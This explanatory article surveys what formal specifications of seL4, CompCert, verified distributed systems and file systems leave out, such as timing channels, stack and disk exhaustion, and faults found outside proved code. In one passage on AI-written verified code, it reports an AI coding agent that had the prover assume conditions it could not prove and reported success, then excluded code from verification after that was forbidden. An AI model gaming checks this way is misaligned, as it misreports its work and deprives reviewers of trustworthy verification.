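# What functional models of operating systems, file systems and protocols leave out: timing, resource exhaustion and hidden channels

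## What does a functional model of an interface say, and what does it leave unsaid?

A functional specification, or functional model, is a mathematical description of which results and state changes each operation of a software interface may produce. Engineers write such specifications for operating systems, the file systems that keep data on disk, and the protocols computers use to exchange messages. They can then prove that the code conforms to the specification, usually with a program that checks every step of the proof. Most functional specifications omit how long an operation takes, what happens when memory or disk space runs out, how programs compete for the processor, and what one program can learn from another's use of the same hardware. These omissions are usually deliberate, and the value of a proof depends a good deal on how the specification makes them.

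### State machines and Hoare triples

A functional specification is usually a state machine, which consists of a set of possible states and, for each operation, a rule giving the results and new states it may lead to. For example, a ticket dispenser could be modeled with a single operation, *take*, and a state that is the number n on the next ticket. *Take* returns n and changes the state to n + 1. This specification leaves out the speed of the printer and the length of the paper roll.

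One can write the same rule as a Hoare triple, which consists of a precondition P, a program Q and a postcondition R. If P holds before Q starts, then R holds when Q finishes. For the dispenser, P is "the state is n", Q is *take*, and R is "the result is n and the state is n + 1". *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), by the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, introduced the notation and applies it to a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 7 and y = 2, r runs through 7, 5, 3 and 1, and q ends at 3. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is less than y. The equation is true at the start and stays true because each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to the product y × q. The loop stops only when r is less than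 y, which proves the second part of the postcondition.

If y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so the loop never ends. The triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare noted this, and added that a program might also fail to finish because it exceeds the range of the machine's numbers, the size of its storage or a time limit set by the operating system. He advised proving that programs avoid infinite loops, but otherwise proving results on condition that the program finishes, and relying on the machine to give a warning if it had to abandon the run. The triple also leaves out running time. Dividing a million by 1 this way takes a million subtractions and dividing it by 500,000 takes two, but the same triple describes both.

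### A file write, specified

Suppose a program asks the operating system to write some bytes to a file it has opened. In a toy specification, the state records the sequence of bytes in each file. For each open handle (the number a program uses to refer to an open file), the state also records its file and the position where the next write begins. The call write(h, b) passes a handle h and a sequence b of n bytes.

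The precondition is that h belongs to an open file f, that its position p lies within f or at its end, and that n is at least 1. The postcondition has four parts:

- The call returns a number k between 1 and n.
- The first k bytes of b now occupy f from position p onward, and every other byte of f keeps its value.
- The position of h is now p + k.
- All other files and handles are as they were.

If the file holds "report", the position is 6 and the program writes "ing", the call may return 3 and leave "reporting" in the file. It may also return 1 and leave "reporti", and the program then has to call again to write "ng".

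So the specification limits the return value to a range and fixes exactly which bytes end up where. It has no term for duration, so a write that takes an hour satisfies it as well as one that takes a microsecond. The call might also wait in a queue behind other programs' writes, but the specification describes only the states before and after the call. The state includes no disk size, so files can grow without limit. On a full disk, a real system cannot meet the postcondition, because k must be at least 1. It must either return something outside the specification or never return. If it never returns, the triple holds vacuously, as it does for division by zero.

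The last omission is the effect of a write on how long other files take to read. The fourth part of the postcondition guarantees only that their contents stay the same. A large write can push another program's data out of a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. That program's next read then returns the same bytes but takes longer.

### Refinement and nondeterminism

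A specification only describes a system. Refinement, a proof that every behaviour of an implementation is one its specification allows, links that description to running code. The main example from here on is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware, and a microkernel is a kernel reduced to a few basic mechanisms. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C refine an abstract specification of what each system call does.

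Their technique, forward simulation, works one step at a time. The prover chooses a relation between the states of the implementation and the states of the specification. For the toy file system, it would link a disk of numbered blocks to the byte sequences stored in those blocks. The prover then shows that whenever the implementation can step from a state s to a state s′, the specification can step from any state related to s to one related to s′. If the two start in related states, the specification can therefore match every run of the implementation.

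The specification is often nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several outcomes without fixing which will occur. The number k in the toy write is one example. In seL4 the plainest example is the scheduler, the code that decides which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. A more detailed specification one layer down requires the scheduler to take threads in order of priority, and in turn within each priority. The C code follows this rule, which the abstract specification allows.

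Refinement is very useful in practice because any property that can be written as a Hoare triple and proved of the abstract specification also holds for the C code. It cannot establish properties that the specification doesn't guarantee. For example, a scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract scheduling rule, so that rule alone doesn't guarantee that a given thread will ever run.

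### Why the omissions are usually deliberate

Portability is the oldest reason for leaving timing out of a functional model. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a line of six computer models that were all to run the same programs, though their speeds differed by a factor of 50. Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, used the word "architecture" for the conceptual structure and functional behaviour that a programmer sees, as distinct from the circuits that produce that behaviour. The smallest model moved data 8 bits at a time and the largest moved 64. If the architecture had fixed the time for an addition, at most one model could have conformed. The compatibility guarantee therefore covered only valid programs whose logic did not depend implicitly on execution time, and it required the new machine to have at least the storage, devices and optional features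 that the program needed. A program could still depend on time explicitly, for instance by checking a timer.

IBM's "architecture" is now called the instruction-set architecture (ISA), the documented behaviour of a processor's instructions. It normally omits their speed, for the same reasons that a file-system specification omits the speed of a write. A manufacturer can add a larger cache, or have the processor start work on instructions before it knows whether the program will need them, and old software still runs correctly. Heiser (2019), one of seL4's designers, described the ISA as a contract that "intentionally abstracts time away", adequate for functional correctness but not for confidentiality or availability. Heiser's earlier article, *For Safety's Sake* (2018), called for a new contract between hardware and software that exposes the features affecting timing.

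Designers of programming languages face the same choice. Hoare considered a machine whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and asked what 3 + 1 should be. It could have no result, stay at 3, or wrap round to 0. All three versions satisfy the same nine basic axioms of arithmetic, so a proof from those axioms holds on each of them. A programmer who relies on wrap-around has to state an extra axiom explicitly. Hoare thought any language standard must leave such choices open, because otherwise nobody could implement the language efficiently on different hardware.

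Leaving out speed also lets engineers make the code faster without changing the specification. The seL4 kernel has a hand-optimised route, the fastpath, for the most common kinds of message between programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that one such call took 220 processor cycles by the fastpath and 1,522 by the ordinary route. The team proved that the two routes have the same functional behaviour. If the specification had included cycle counts, that theorem would have been false, and every later speed improvement would have required revising the proof.

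Leaving detail out of a specification also saves labour, because every later proof has to deal with the detail it includes. The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. In the same notation, the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code, and it uses simpler concepts. The team later used the abstract specification to prove that programs cannot modify data without authority, which took 7.4 person-months. The corresponding proof about reading data took about 41 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimated that doing it directly on the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

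### Three ways to treat an awkward matter

A specification can assume that a complication never occurs, allow any outcome when it does, or model what happens. A specification of the toy file write can treat a full disk in any of these ways, but the resulting theorems guarantee quite different things.

As it stands, the toy specification contains no disk size, so it applies only where space never runs out. A theorem of this kind depends on a condition that someone has to check by other means, and where the condition fails, the theorem guarantees nothing. How much this matters depends on the theorem. Leaving out time does no harm to a theorem that the right bytes end up in the file, because that is true at any speed. It does matter for a claim that no other program can find out what was written, which is false if the time an operation takes reveals the secret.

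A specification can allow for full disks nondeterministically by letting the call return the error "no space" and change nothing, at any time and for any reason. A program proved correct against this specification will handle full disks, but a file system that always returned "no space" and never stored a byte would also satisfy it. Nondeterminism is therefore a poor way to specify what users want from the system, but it works well for things the system does not control. In the seL4 proofs, for example, user programs may make arbitrary changes to any memory they can reach, so the theorems hold for buggy and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. Nondeterminism also makes secrecy harder to prove, because an implementation might use a secret to choose between the permitted outcomes. The seL4 team had to remove the choices visible to programs from their specification before they could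 prove confidentiality.

To model running out of space, a specification must include the number of free bytes in the state and define exactly when a write call fails. A proof that a write succeeds when there is room for it requires both. The seL4 kernel handles its own memory in roughly this way. It creates a new object only when a program with the necessary authority supplies a region of free memory to hold it, and the specification includes the size of that region.

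A model can be wrong. Klein and colleagues reported a development board that frequently produced spurious interrupts (signals a device sends when it needs the processor to respond). In their hardware model, an interrupt that the kernel has switched off never arrives, so any code for handling one counts as dead code, which a programmer might delete. They could have changed the model to include the fault, but only after someone had noticed it on the board.

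Real specifications mix all three treatments, sometimes within one component. The seL4 kernel sets up a hardware timer when it starts, and the timer then interrupts at regular intervals. The proofs cover what the kernel does at each tick but leave out the timer itself, so the specification can count ticks but cannot relate them to seconds. Klein and colleagues allowed operations on unmodelled hardware to change the hardware's own state in any way, but assumed that these operations never affect the C program's memory. Some omitted matters can still be addressed indirectly. The Trustworthy Systems group at UNSW Sydney, which does much of the work on seL4, is trying to verify protection against timing leaks as a functional property, without reasoning explicitly about time.

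### The layers of the seL4 proof and its published assumptions

By 2014 the seL4 proofs connected five layers, each to the next. The top layer consists of two security properties, integrity (no program changes data without authority) and confidentiality (no program learns information without authority). The layers below it are, in order, the abstract specification, the executable specification (which contains the data structures and algorithms), the C code, and the binary (the machine instructions that the processor executes). Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, checks the proofs down to the C code. The last step, from C to binary, uses several other tools and removes the need to trust the compiler, but the full chain is not a single theorem in one system.

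Not every version of the kernel has all the layers of proof. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists every layer for one 32-bit Arm board, but only functional correctness, without the fastpath, for 64-bit Intel processors. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V as the processors for which the step from C to binary is proved. The verification company Proofcraft has since finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, as it announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

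There is also a gap between the abstract specification and what programmers expect of the kernel. A programmer who reads the seL4 manual expects each call to do what its description implies, and these expectations could be written as Hoare triples. Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, a 2026 abstract, that nobody has proved that the abstract specification meets them. This is hardest to prove for calls that wait. A program that asks to receive a signal may stop until another program sends one, and any number of unrelated system calls and interrupts can happen in the meantime. The specification describes each entry into the kernel separately, so a triple for the whole call has to cover the start, the end and everything in between. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had attempted this for calls that wait on another program, and described proofs for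 some seL4 cases as almost complete.

What the proofs take for granted is a matter of public record. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* contains these items:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for operating the hardware directly, are correct.
- Hardware: the processor works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
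- Hardware management: the kernel handles caches and the translation lookaside buffer (a store of recent address translations) correctly, and they have no effect on its behaviour.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines have loaded the kernel and brought it into a consistent initial state.
- Virtual memory: the developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. The checker verifies those conditions but cannot tell whether one is missing.
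- Direct memory access: devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or do not misbehave. Otherwise a faulty network card could overwrite the kernel, so someone has to verify the drivers for such devices.
- Side channels: the model of the hardware includes every route by which information can travel.

The developers acknowledge on the page that the last assumption is false. They add that only the confidentiality proof depends on it, not the proofs of functional correctness and integrity. Functional correctness and integrity concern what the kernel does to the system's state, and a write to the wrong address is wrong whether or not anybody can detect it. Confidentiality concerns what a program can find out, so its proof needs a complete list of what a program can observe, and execution time is missing from that list. According to the seL4 project, the confidentiality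 proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel, where information passes through stored values, but no timing channels.

The seL4 proofs cover availability only in part. The project's proofs page lists it among the security properties proved, meaning that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. But a program that gets its memory and its turn on the processor can still get them too late. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the integrity and confidentiality results do not cover this timing aspect of availability. They left it to a separate analysis of the kernel's worst-case execution time, which uses its own model of the processor.

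## What faults have been found in verified systems outside their models?

Each of seL4's published assumptions is a place where a verified system could fail. Researchers have tested and audited several other verified systems to see where they fail in practice. They found very few faults in the proved code itself; most were in the unverified code around it, in the specification, or in the tools that check the proof.

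### Wrong assumptions about networks, disks and memory

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar guarantees only causal consistency; for instance, a client who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

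The team read the code and specifications for hidden assumptions and checked whether bugs known from one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the servers with a fuzzer, a tool that subjects a program to unusual or random conditions. It duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls return errors, all of which can happen on a real operating system. They found 16 bugs, of which two were in specifications, three in verification tools and eleven in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

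One of them concerned *recv*, the system call that reads data from a network connection. Like the toy write, *recv* may transfer only some of the bytes. Verdi's shim layer treated the result of a single call as a client's whole request, so the server crashed when decoding a partial one.

Another fault affected recovery after a crash. Verdi saved its state to a snapshot file every 1,000 events. If a restarting server could not open this file, it treated the snapshot as nonexistent. But opening a file can also fail because the kernel is short of memory or too many files are open. In those cases, the server silently ignored the snapshot and could answer as if none of the earlier operations had happened.

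Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, although the algorithm they implemented assumes a reliable network. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update on top of a newer one. The developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in their model. That is correct, but a client of the real system could still read wrong data.

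The most awkward case involved stack space, the memory a program uses to keep track of nested function calls. When a Verdi server recovered after missing more than 500,000 requests, the lead server built a list of the missing entries with a function that calls itself once per entry. The lead server ran out of stack space and crashed, and the recovering server could then crash the others in the same way. The proof tool had generated this function from verified code. Fonseca and colleagues counted the bug under the shim layer, but one could equally call it a fault in the proved part, because the proof did not cover stack space.

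Yang, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern six years earlier in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves like the source program.

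Testers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. One of them made a program evaluate −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two further bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had assumed that the assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, would reject numbers that were too large, and it did. Csmith later found missing cases in versions 2.0 and 2.1 that made the compiler stop with an internal error rather than produce wrong code, according to a reply posted under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*.

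*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the best-documented recent audit, reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the verification company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, an inconsistency in byte order, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another of these occurred when hpke-rs ran out of message numbers. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, explains that the library used a 32-bit counter that wrapped round to 0 after its largest value, so it would reuse numbers that must never repeat under the same key.

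### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

A sound proof can also establish less than its readers expect. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each request only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include this guarantee. They noted this in a source code comment.

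IronFleet also had a fault in the program that ran the verifier on each file. If the prover crashed, this program failed to detect the crash message and reported success, even for code with a false assertion. The IronFleet package included incompatible libraries that caused this crash. None of the serious tool bugs in the study were in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

Kobeissi's other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software described three of them in detail, all in libcrux's version of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. One was a rounding error in the specification of a function that divides by 2^d. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, one adds N/2 before dividing and then drops the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead of half of 2^d. That number is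 right for the function above it, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1, the specification turned 0 into 832, but the standard requires 0.

The running code had the correct formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. But the build system accepted the relevant module without checking its proof. In another module, a lemma stated that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, so nobody noticed the error, and the project's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

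Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had defended the company's methods in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that not all of libcrux was verified yet, that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, and that the team accepted a change only after it passed verification again. Symbolic Software answered that no automated run in the repository switched on the slow proofs. The firm sells security audits and was in an open dispute with Cryspen, so its harsher judgements should be treated with some caution, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Kobeissi found the same types of failure around the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, but reported that the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran them automatically.

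AI systems now write verified code too, and they make similar mistakes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of about 78,000 lines of security software, most of which AI coding agents wrote and verified. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions it generated, but for most modules these conditions only ruled out run-time errors such as overflows, not incorrect results. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs to the session key calculation. Every proof still passed, and the fault was discovered when the program could not exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

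On another occasion the agent could not prove some conditions, so it had the prover assume them and reported success. Philipp caught this in review, and a new rule forbade it. The agent then excluded code from verification in many places instead.

### Deployment constraints and side effects

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, that a proof applies only to a model. Whether a real system is secure is an empirical question, and the proof helps to answer it only where the model matches reality. They compare the assumptions to the small print of an insurance policy, which few policyholders read and fewer can check. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

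Their best example comes from seL4. When Murray and others described the kernel's confidentiality proof, they warned that it would not detect a leak through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor for which the team had verified the kernel. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between threads, so one thread could conceivably have signalled to another. The hardware model omitted this state because the kernel did not use it. The researchers then used a detailed model of the ISA to look for other cases, and proved confidentiality and integrity properties of that model.

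Some assumptions restrict how people can use the system. seL4's confidentiality proof requires the kernel's delivery of device interrupts to programs to be switched off, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. This is sensible for strict isolation, because seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another. But someone who needs interrupts and only wants to keep programs' memory separate cannot use the theorem. A weaker version might well be provable, but as of 2018 nobody had proved one.

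Engineers may also change a system to make a proof about it easier. Murray and van Oorschot call such changes, together with the restrictions on use, the side effects of a proof. They ask how far these overlap with the changes that would stop real attacks. Some would also stop attacks, while others only make the system slower or less convenient. A few may do harm. For example, the scheduler that seL4's developers introduced for the proof about storage channels might itself create timing channels. A change can also leave the original system unproved. Two cryptographers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse it with standard techniques. Their proof applies to the modified protocol, which nobody had deployed.

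Murray and van Oorschot also describe proofs as brittle. Changing one line of code can invalidate a lot of reasoning, and there is no accepted way to measure a proof's remaining value when one of its assumptions is false. They expect some value to remain, and the distributed systems suggest they are right. Verdi's assumptions about disks and networks were wrong in several ways, yet its implementation of the Raft protocol seems to have been correct.

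AI has since made long proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to check the assumptions. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's protocol library at the level of machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust. The proofs described in *Pre-QED* (2026) are typically about 600,000 lines long and need almost no manual review, but they cover only the calls that a fixed test program makes to a library.

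### How much the counts can show

The same studies contain strong evidence in favour of verification. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in how the three systems implemented their protocols and found none. They counted 12 such errors in one year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. Yang and colleagues found 49 bugs in the middle end of the compiler GCC, the part that optimises code, and 75 in LLVM's, but none in CompCert's. They also spent about six years of processor time testing a development version of CompCert and found no case in which it generated wrong code.

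Bhargavan reports a similar pattern in HACL\*, an older cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code, plus about 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code. Its developers had to correct a specification twice in nine years, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

Fonseca and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Proved code can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it. In libcrux, the rounding error was in the specification, and the running code was correct.

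These figures are not failure rates. Fonseca and colleagues studied three prototypes and cannot know how many bugs they missed. They also warn against comparing their bug counts with those for the unverified systems, which are larger and have many more features and users. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so CompCert's clean record does not cover those features.

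A lack of bugs also doesn't always show that the proof prevented them. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign to prove parts of an existing, widely used library free of certain memory errors. The campaign found incorrect documentation and missing safety annotations, but no new memory-safety vulnerabilities. The paper interprets the lack of new vulnerabilities as a sign that earlier testing had worked well.

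*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) comes closer to giving a rate because it started from known defects. It tested a weaker form of verification, which checks one piece of a program at a time and follows loops only up to a set number of repetitions. Of 89 known vulnerabilities, the standard procedure exposed 66 (74%). Another 8 appeared only after the researchers raised a limit or included more of the surrounding code, and 15 never appeared. The proofs also revealed 19 new defects. The study measures how often limited checks miss a memory error, and its results cannot be applied to full proofs like seL4's.

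All these studies looked mainly for crashes, wrong results and gaps in proofs. A program that leaks a secret through its timing can pass such tests, so the low fault counts in proved code are not evidence that timing leaks are rare.

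## What happens to a proof when memory or disk space runs out?

Several of the faults above occurred because a finite resource ran out. Verdi's lead server used up its stack space, and hpke-rs used up its message numbers. Proofs treat limits on memory and disk space in very different ways. Compiler proofs usually assume that there is always enough memory. File-system specifications tend to let a call fail for lack of space at any time, whether or not the disk is full. Fewer proofs keep track of how many bytes are in use.

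### Compilers and unlimited memory

CompCert's main theorem relates a mathematical model of the source program to one of the compiled code. Both models have infinite memory, so a request for memory always succeeds and function calls can nest to any depth.

The paper on the part of CompCert that produces machine code, *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), explains why this assumption is hard to remove. The heap, the memory that a program requests and releases as it runs, causes little trouble because compiled code makes exactly the same requests and releases as the source program. But the compiler determines how much of the stack each function call takes. Compiled code may need stack space for variables that do not fit into the processor's registers and for the return address, and neither use appears in the source. Suppose a function keeps 8 bytes of data on the stack and calls itself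 until 1,000 calls are open at once. Counting at the source level gives 8,000 bytes. If the compiler adds 24 bytes per call, the compiled program needs 32,000 bytes and overflows a 16,000-byte stack, even though that stack is twice the size the source-level count requires.

The theorem guarantees nothing about a run that overflows the stack. On a desktop computer, the operating system usually kills the program. On a small device without memory protection, the stack may grow into other data and silently overwrite it, so the program can continue with wrong values even though its proof is sound.

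CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language, makes a weaker assumption. Its correctness theorem allows the machine code to stop early with an out-of-memory error, as long as its output up to then matches the source program's. This is closer to how real machines behave, but the theorem on its own would also hold for a compiler whose programs all stopped with this error before doing anything.

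### File systems that may report a full disk at any time

*SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of the file-system part of POSIX, the standard that defines calls such as open, read and write on Unix-like systems. The team used the model to test real file systems, running more than 21,000 test scripts on about 40 system configurations. A test program makes a series of calls and records the results, and a checker decides whether the model allows them.

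SibylFS does not model free space or many other limits, such as the number of entries in a directory. Ridge and colleagues excluded the errors for memory shortage and physical disk faults because, from a modelling perspective, these could occur at any time. This is sensible for a testing tool, because if the model let every call return "out of memory", the checker would accept a file system that never returned anything else. Instead, the checker flags the error, and a person can find out whether memory was really short. For an earlier version of the model, the team proved that a call returning an error leaves the file system unchanged. They also proved that the model determines whether a call succeeds or fails, but only where no resource limit is involved.

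The specification of BilbyFs, a Linux file system for flash memory, includes errors caused by running out of memory or disk space. Amani and Murray explain in *Specifying a Realistic File System* (2015) that BilbyFs collects changes in memory and writes them to the flash chip later. The specification therefore contains both the contents of the chip and an ordered list of pending changes. Suppose changes A and B are pending and a program creates a file, which is change C. The specification adds C to the end of the list, then lets any number of changes, from none to all three, move from the front of the list to the chip. If all three reach the chip, the call must report success. Otherwise it may report success, a disk fault, or a lack of space or memory. After an error, C is no longer on the list, while A and B are either on the chip or still pending.

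These rules exclude some plausible bugs. An error must not lose A or B, and the code must not report failure once it has written everything. It therefore cannot request memory after the last write, because that request might fail when only success is allowed. In practice, programmers obtain everything an operation needs before they start writing. But the rules permit an error whenever a change is still pending, and C counts as a pending change. A version of BilbyFs that never wrote anything and returned "no space" for every attempt to create a file would satisfy them. By 2015 the team had completed the proof for one operation, *fsync*, which writes all pending changes to the chip.

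*Verifying the DaisyNFS concurrent and crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning* (Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a verified file server that other computers reach over a network. Its specification says that many operations may return an out-of-space error. Every error must leave the files unchanged, which is stricter than the published standard for the protocol. The server can guarantee this easily because it runs each operation as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, and abandons the transaction when something goes wrong. The proof doesn't show that DaisyNFS reports the correct amount of free space, because the operation that reports it has no meaningful specification.

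The server's allocator, which finds free blocks, works outside the transactions. The proof allows it to return any block number. The rest of the server treats that number as a hint and checks it against a table on the disk before using the block. A wrong hint therefore cannot damage an existing file, but it could lead to a "no space" error on a disk with plenty of room.

A proof of liveness, which shows that every call eventually finishes, would not help here. *Using Dynamically Layered Definite Releases for Verifying the RefFS File System* (2024) presents the first concurrent file system with a machine-checked proof of both liveness and safety. Operations in RefFS cannot get stuck waiting for each other. But a call that returns "no space" has finished, so a file system that returned this error for every call would still be live.

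An unnecessary "no space" error can do a lot of damage in the program that receives it. The database PostgreSQL records changes in a log before it applies them. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *ENOSPC* page, if the disk is full when the server writes to this log, the server deliberately crashes and runs its recovery procedure. A file-system specification that permits "no space" at any time therefore also permits the database to crash at any time. Ordinary file systems have had bugs that made them report a full disk when space was available, and others that made them lose track of free blocks.

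### A disk with 100 blocks

Imagine a disk of 100 blocks, all of which hold file data. The state records which blocks of data each file contains, and u is the total number of blocks in all files. The operation append(f, b) adds a block b to the end of file f. A postcondition in the style of the specifications above allows two outcomes:

- The result is "ok", f now ends with b, and nothing else has changed.
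- The result is "no space", and nothing has changed.

As with the toy write, a file system that always returns "no space" satisfies this. It would also pass any proof about crashes, since it never stores any data that a crash could lose. An extra clause requiring the result to be "ok" whenever u is less than 100 before the call excludes it. On an empty disk, the first 100 appends must now succeed. The next one must fail because the disk is full.

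This short clause makes the proof harder because a real file system keeps a list of free blocks instead of calculating u. One has to prove that the length of this list plus u is always 100. The original postcondition requires only that no block belongs to two files and that no block in use is on the free list, so unused blocks don't have to return to the list. Suppose a faulty file system doesn't put a block back on the list when a program deletes a file. After a program creates and deletes a one-block file 100 times, the free list is empty although the disk contains no files, and the file system then reports "no space". The original postcondition allows all of these results. With the extra clause, the proof fails and exposes the bug.

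Real disks also need blocks for bookkeeping. Suppose the record for each file has room for the locations of ten blocks, and a longer file needs an additional index block. If one block is free, appending a block to a four-block file succeeds, but appending one to a ten-block file fails because it also needs an index block. An exact specification would have to include this rule and change whenever the disk layout changed. A looser clause permits "no space" only when fewer than two blocks are free. It leaves the result open when exactly one is free, but it still excludes the file system that always fails, which would be enough for most users.

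Simultaneous operations are harder to specify. If only one block is free, one program's append may take it and then be abandoned for another reason. A second append that runs in the meantime returns "no space", although the block was free before and afterwards. DaisyNFS has a similar problem with deletion. It removes a file in one transaction and recovers the file's blocks in later background transactions. Until those finish, u is lower than the number of blocks in use, and the extra clause would require an operation to succeed when there is no room for it. The specification could count blocks awaiting recovery as used. But then it should also guarantee that recovery eventually finishes, and Chajed and colleagues did not prove liveness for their transactions.

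The clause also restricts only one error. If the specification still permits "disk fault" at any time, a useless file system can return that instead. Nobody can prove that hardware never fails, so the specification would have to include the disk's fault reports and allow "disk fault" only after one of those reports.

### Proved bounds on stack and heap

Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs* (2014) how to carry a stack bound from C source code to machine code. They extended CompCert's models with a record of every function call and return. The proof about the source code gives a bound in terms of each function's frame size, which is the stack space that one call takes. These sizes are unknown until the compiler fills them in.

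Suppose *main* calls f, which calls g, and *main* calls h after f returns. The program uses at most as much stack as the frame of *main* plus either the frames of f and g together or the frame of h, whichever is larger. If the compiler gives *main* 16 bytes, f 32, g 24 and h 48, then f and g together take 56 bytes, which is more than h takes, so the bound is 72 bytes. The bound holds for the machine code because the team proved that compilation preserves the relevant properties of the record of calls and returns.

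Their tool derives such bounds automatically for programs without recursion. Recursive functions need a proof by hand in a version of Hoare logic whose preconditions are amounts of stack space, and the bound is then a formula in the size of the input. A recursive binary search of a million entries needs about 20 nested calls, while the function that crashed Verdi's lead server needed one per entry. With 500,000 entries and, say, 32 bytes per call, that comes to 16 MB, twice the 8 MB of stack that Linux commonly allows. A stack bound would have exposed the problem before anyone ran the server.

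The device-driver language Pancake, which reuses the lower parts of the CakeML compiler, has a similar guarantee. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), the compiler's correctness theorem applies if the machine code has enough stack space, and a further proof shows that a stated bound is enough. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) extends the automatic calculation of resource bounds to programs with exceptions, which exit a function early when something goes wrong.

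Heap bounds are harder to prove for languages with a garbage collector, which finds data that the program can no longer reach and frees the memory. The space such a program needs at any moment depends on which data it can still reach and how the compiler lays it out. Gómez-Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues (2020), in *Do You Have Space for Dessert?*, gave CakeML a space-cost semantics, a model of program execution that also measures reachable data and stack. If someone proves that a program stays within given limits in this model, the program's compiled machine code never stops with an out-of-memory error when it has that much memory.

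This closes the gap in CakeML's original theorem. If a program prints the letter y forever, the original theorem lets the compiled version stop after any number of letters, or before the first. With a space bound, one can prove that the compiled version keeps printing. The proof about space therefore allows liveness results to carry over from the source code to the machine code. However, somebody has to produce the bound for each program, and the proof uses one of the compiler's intermediate languages rather than the source text.

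### Memory for seL4's kernel objects

An operating-system kernel needs memory for its own records, such as the one it keeps for each thread. Most kernels take this memory from a shared pool, so one program that creates thousands of threads can leave too little for the others. When a call fails for lack of memory, the caller may also learn something about what other programs are doing.

The seL4 kernel has no such pool, because programs supply the memory for its objects. At startup, the kernel sets aside a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first user program authority over the rest. For example, a program with a 64 kB region can create 16 objects of 4 kB each, and a request for another returns an error. The program can also give parts of its region to other programs. Before it can reuse memory for something else, the old objects there must be deleted.

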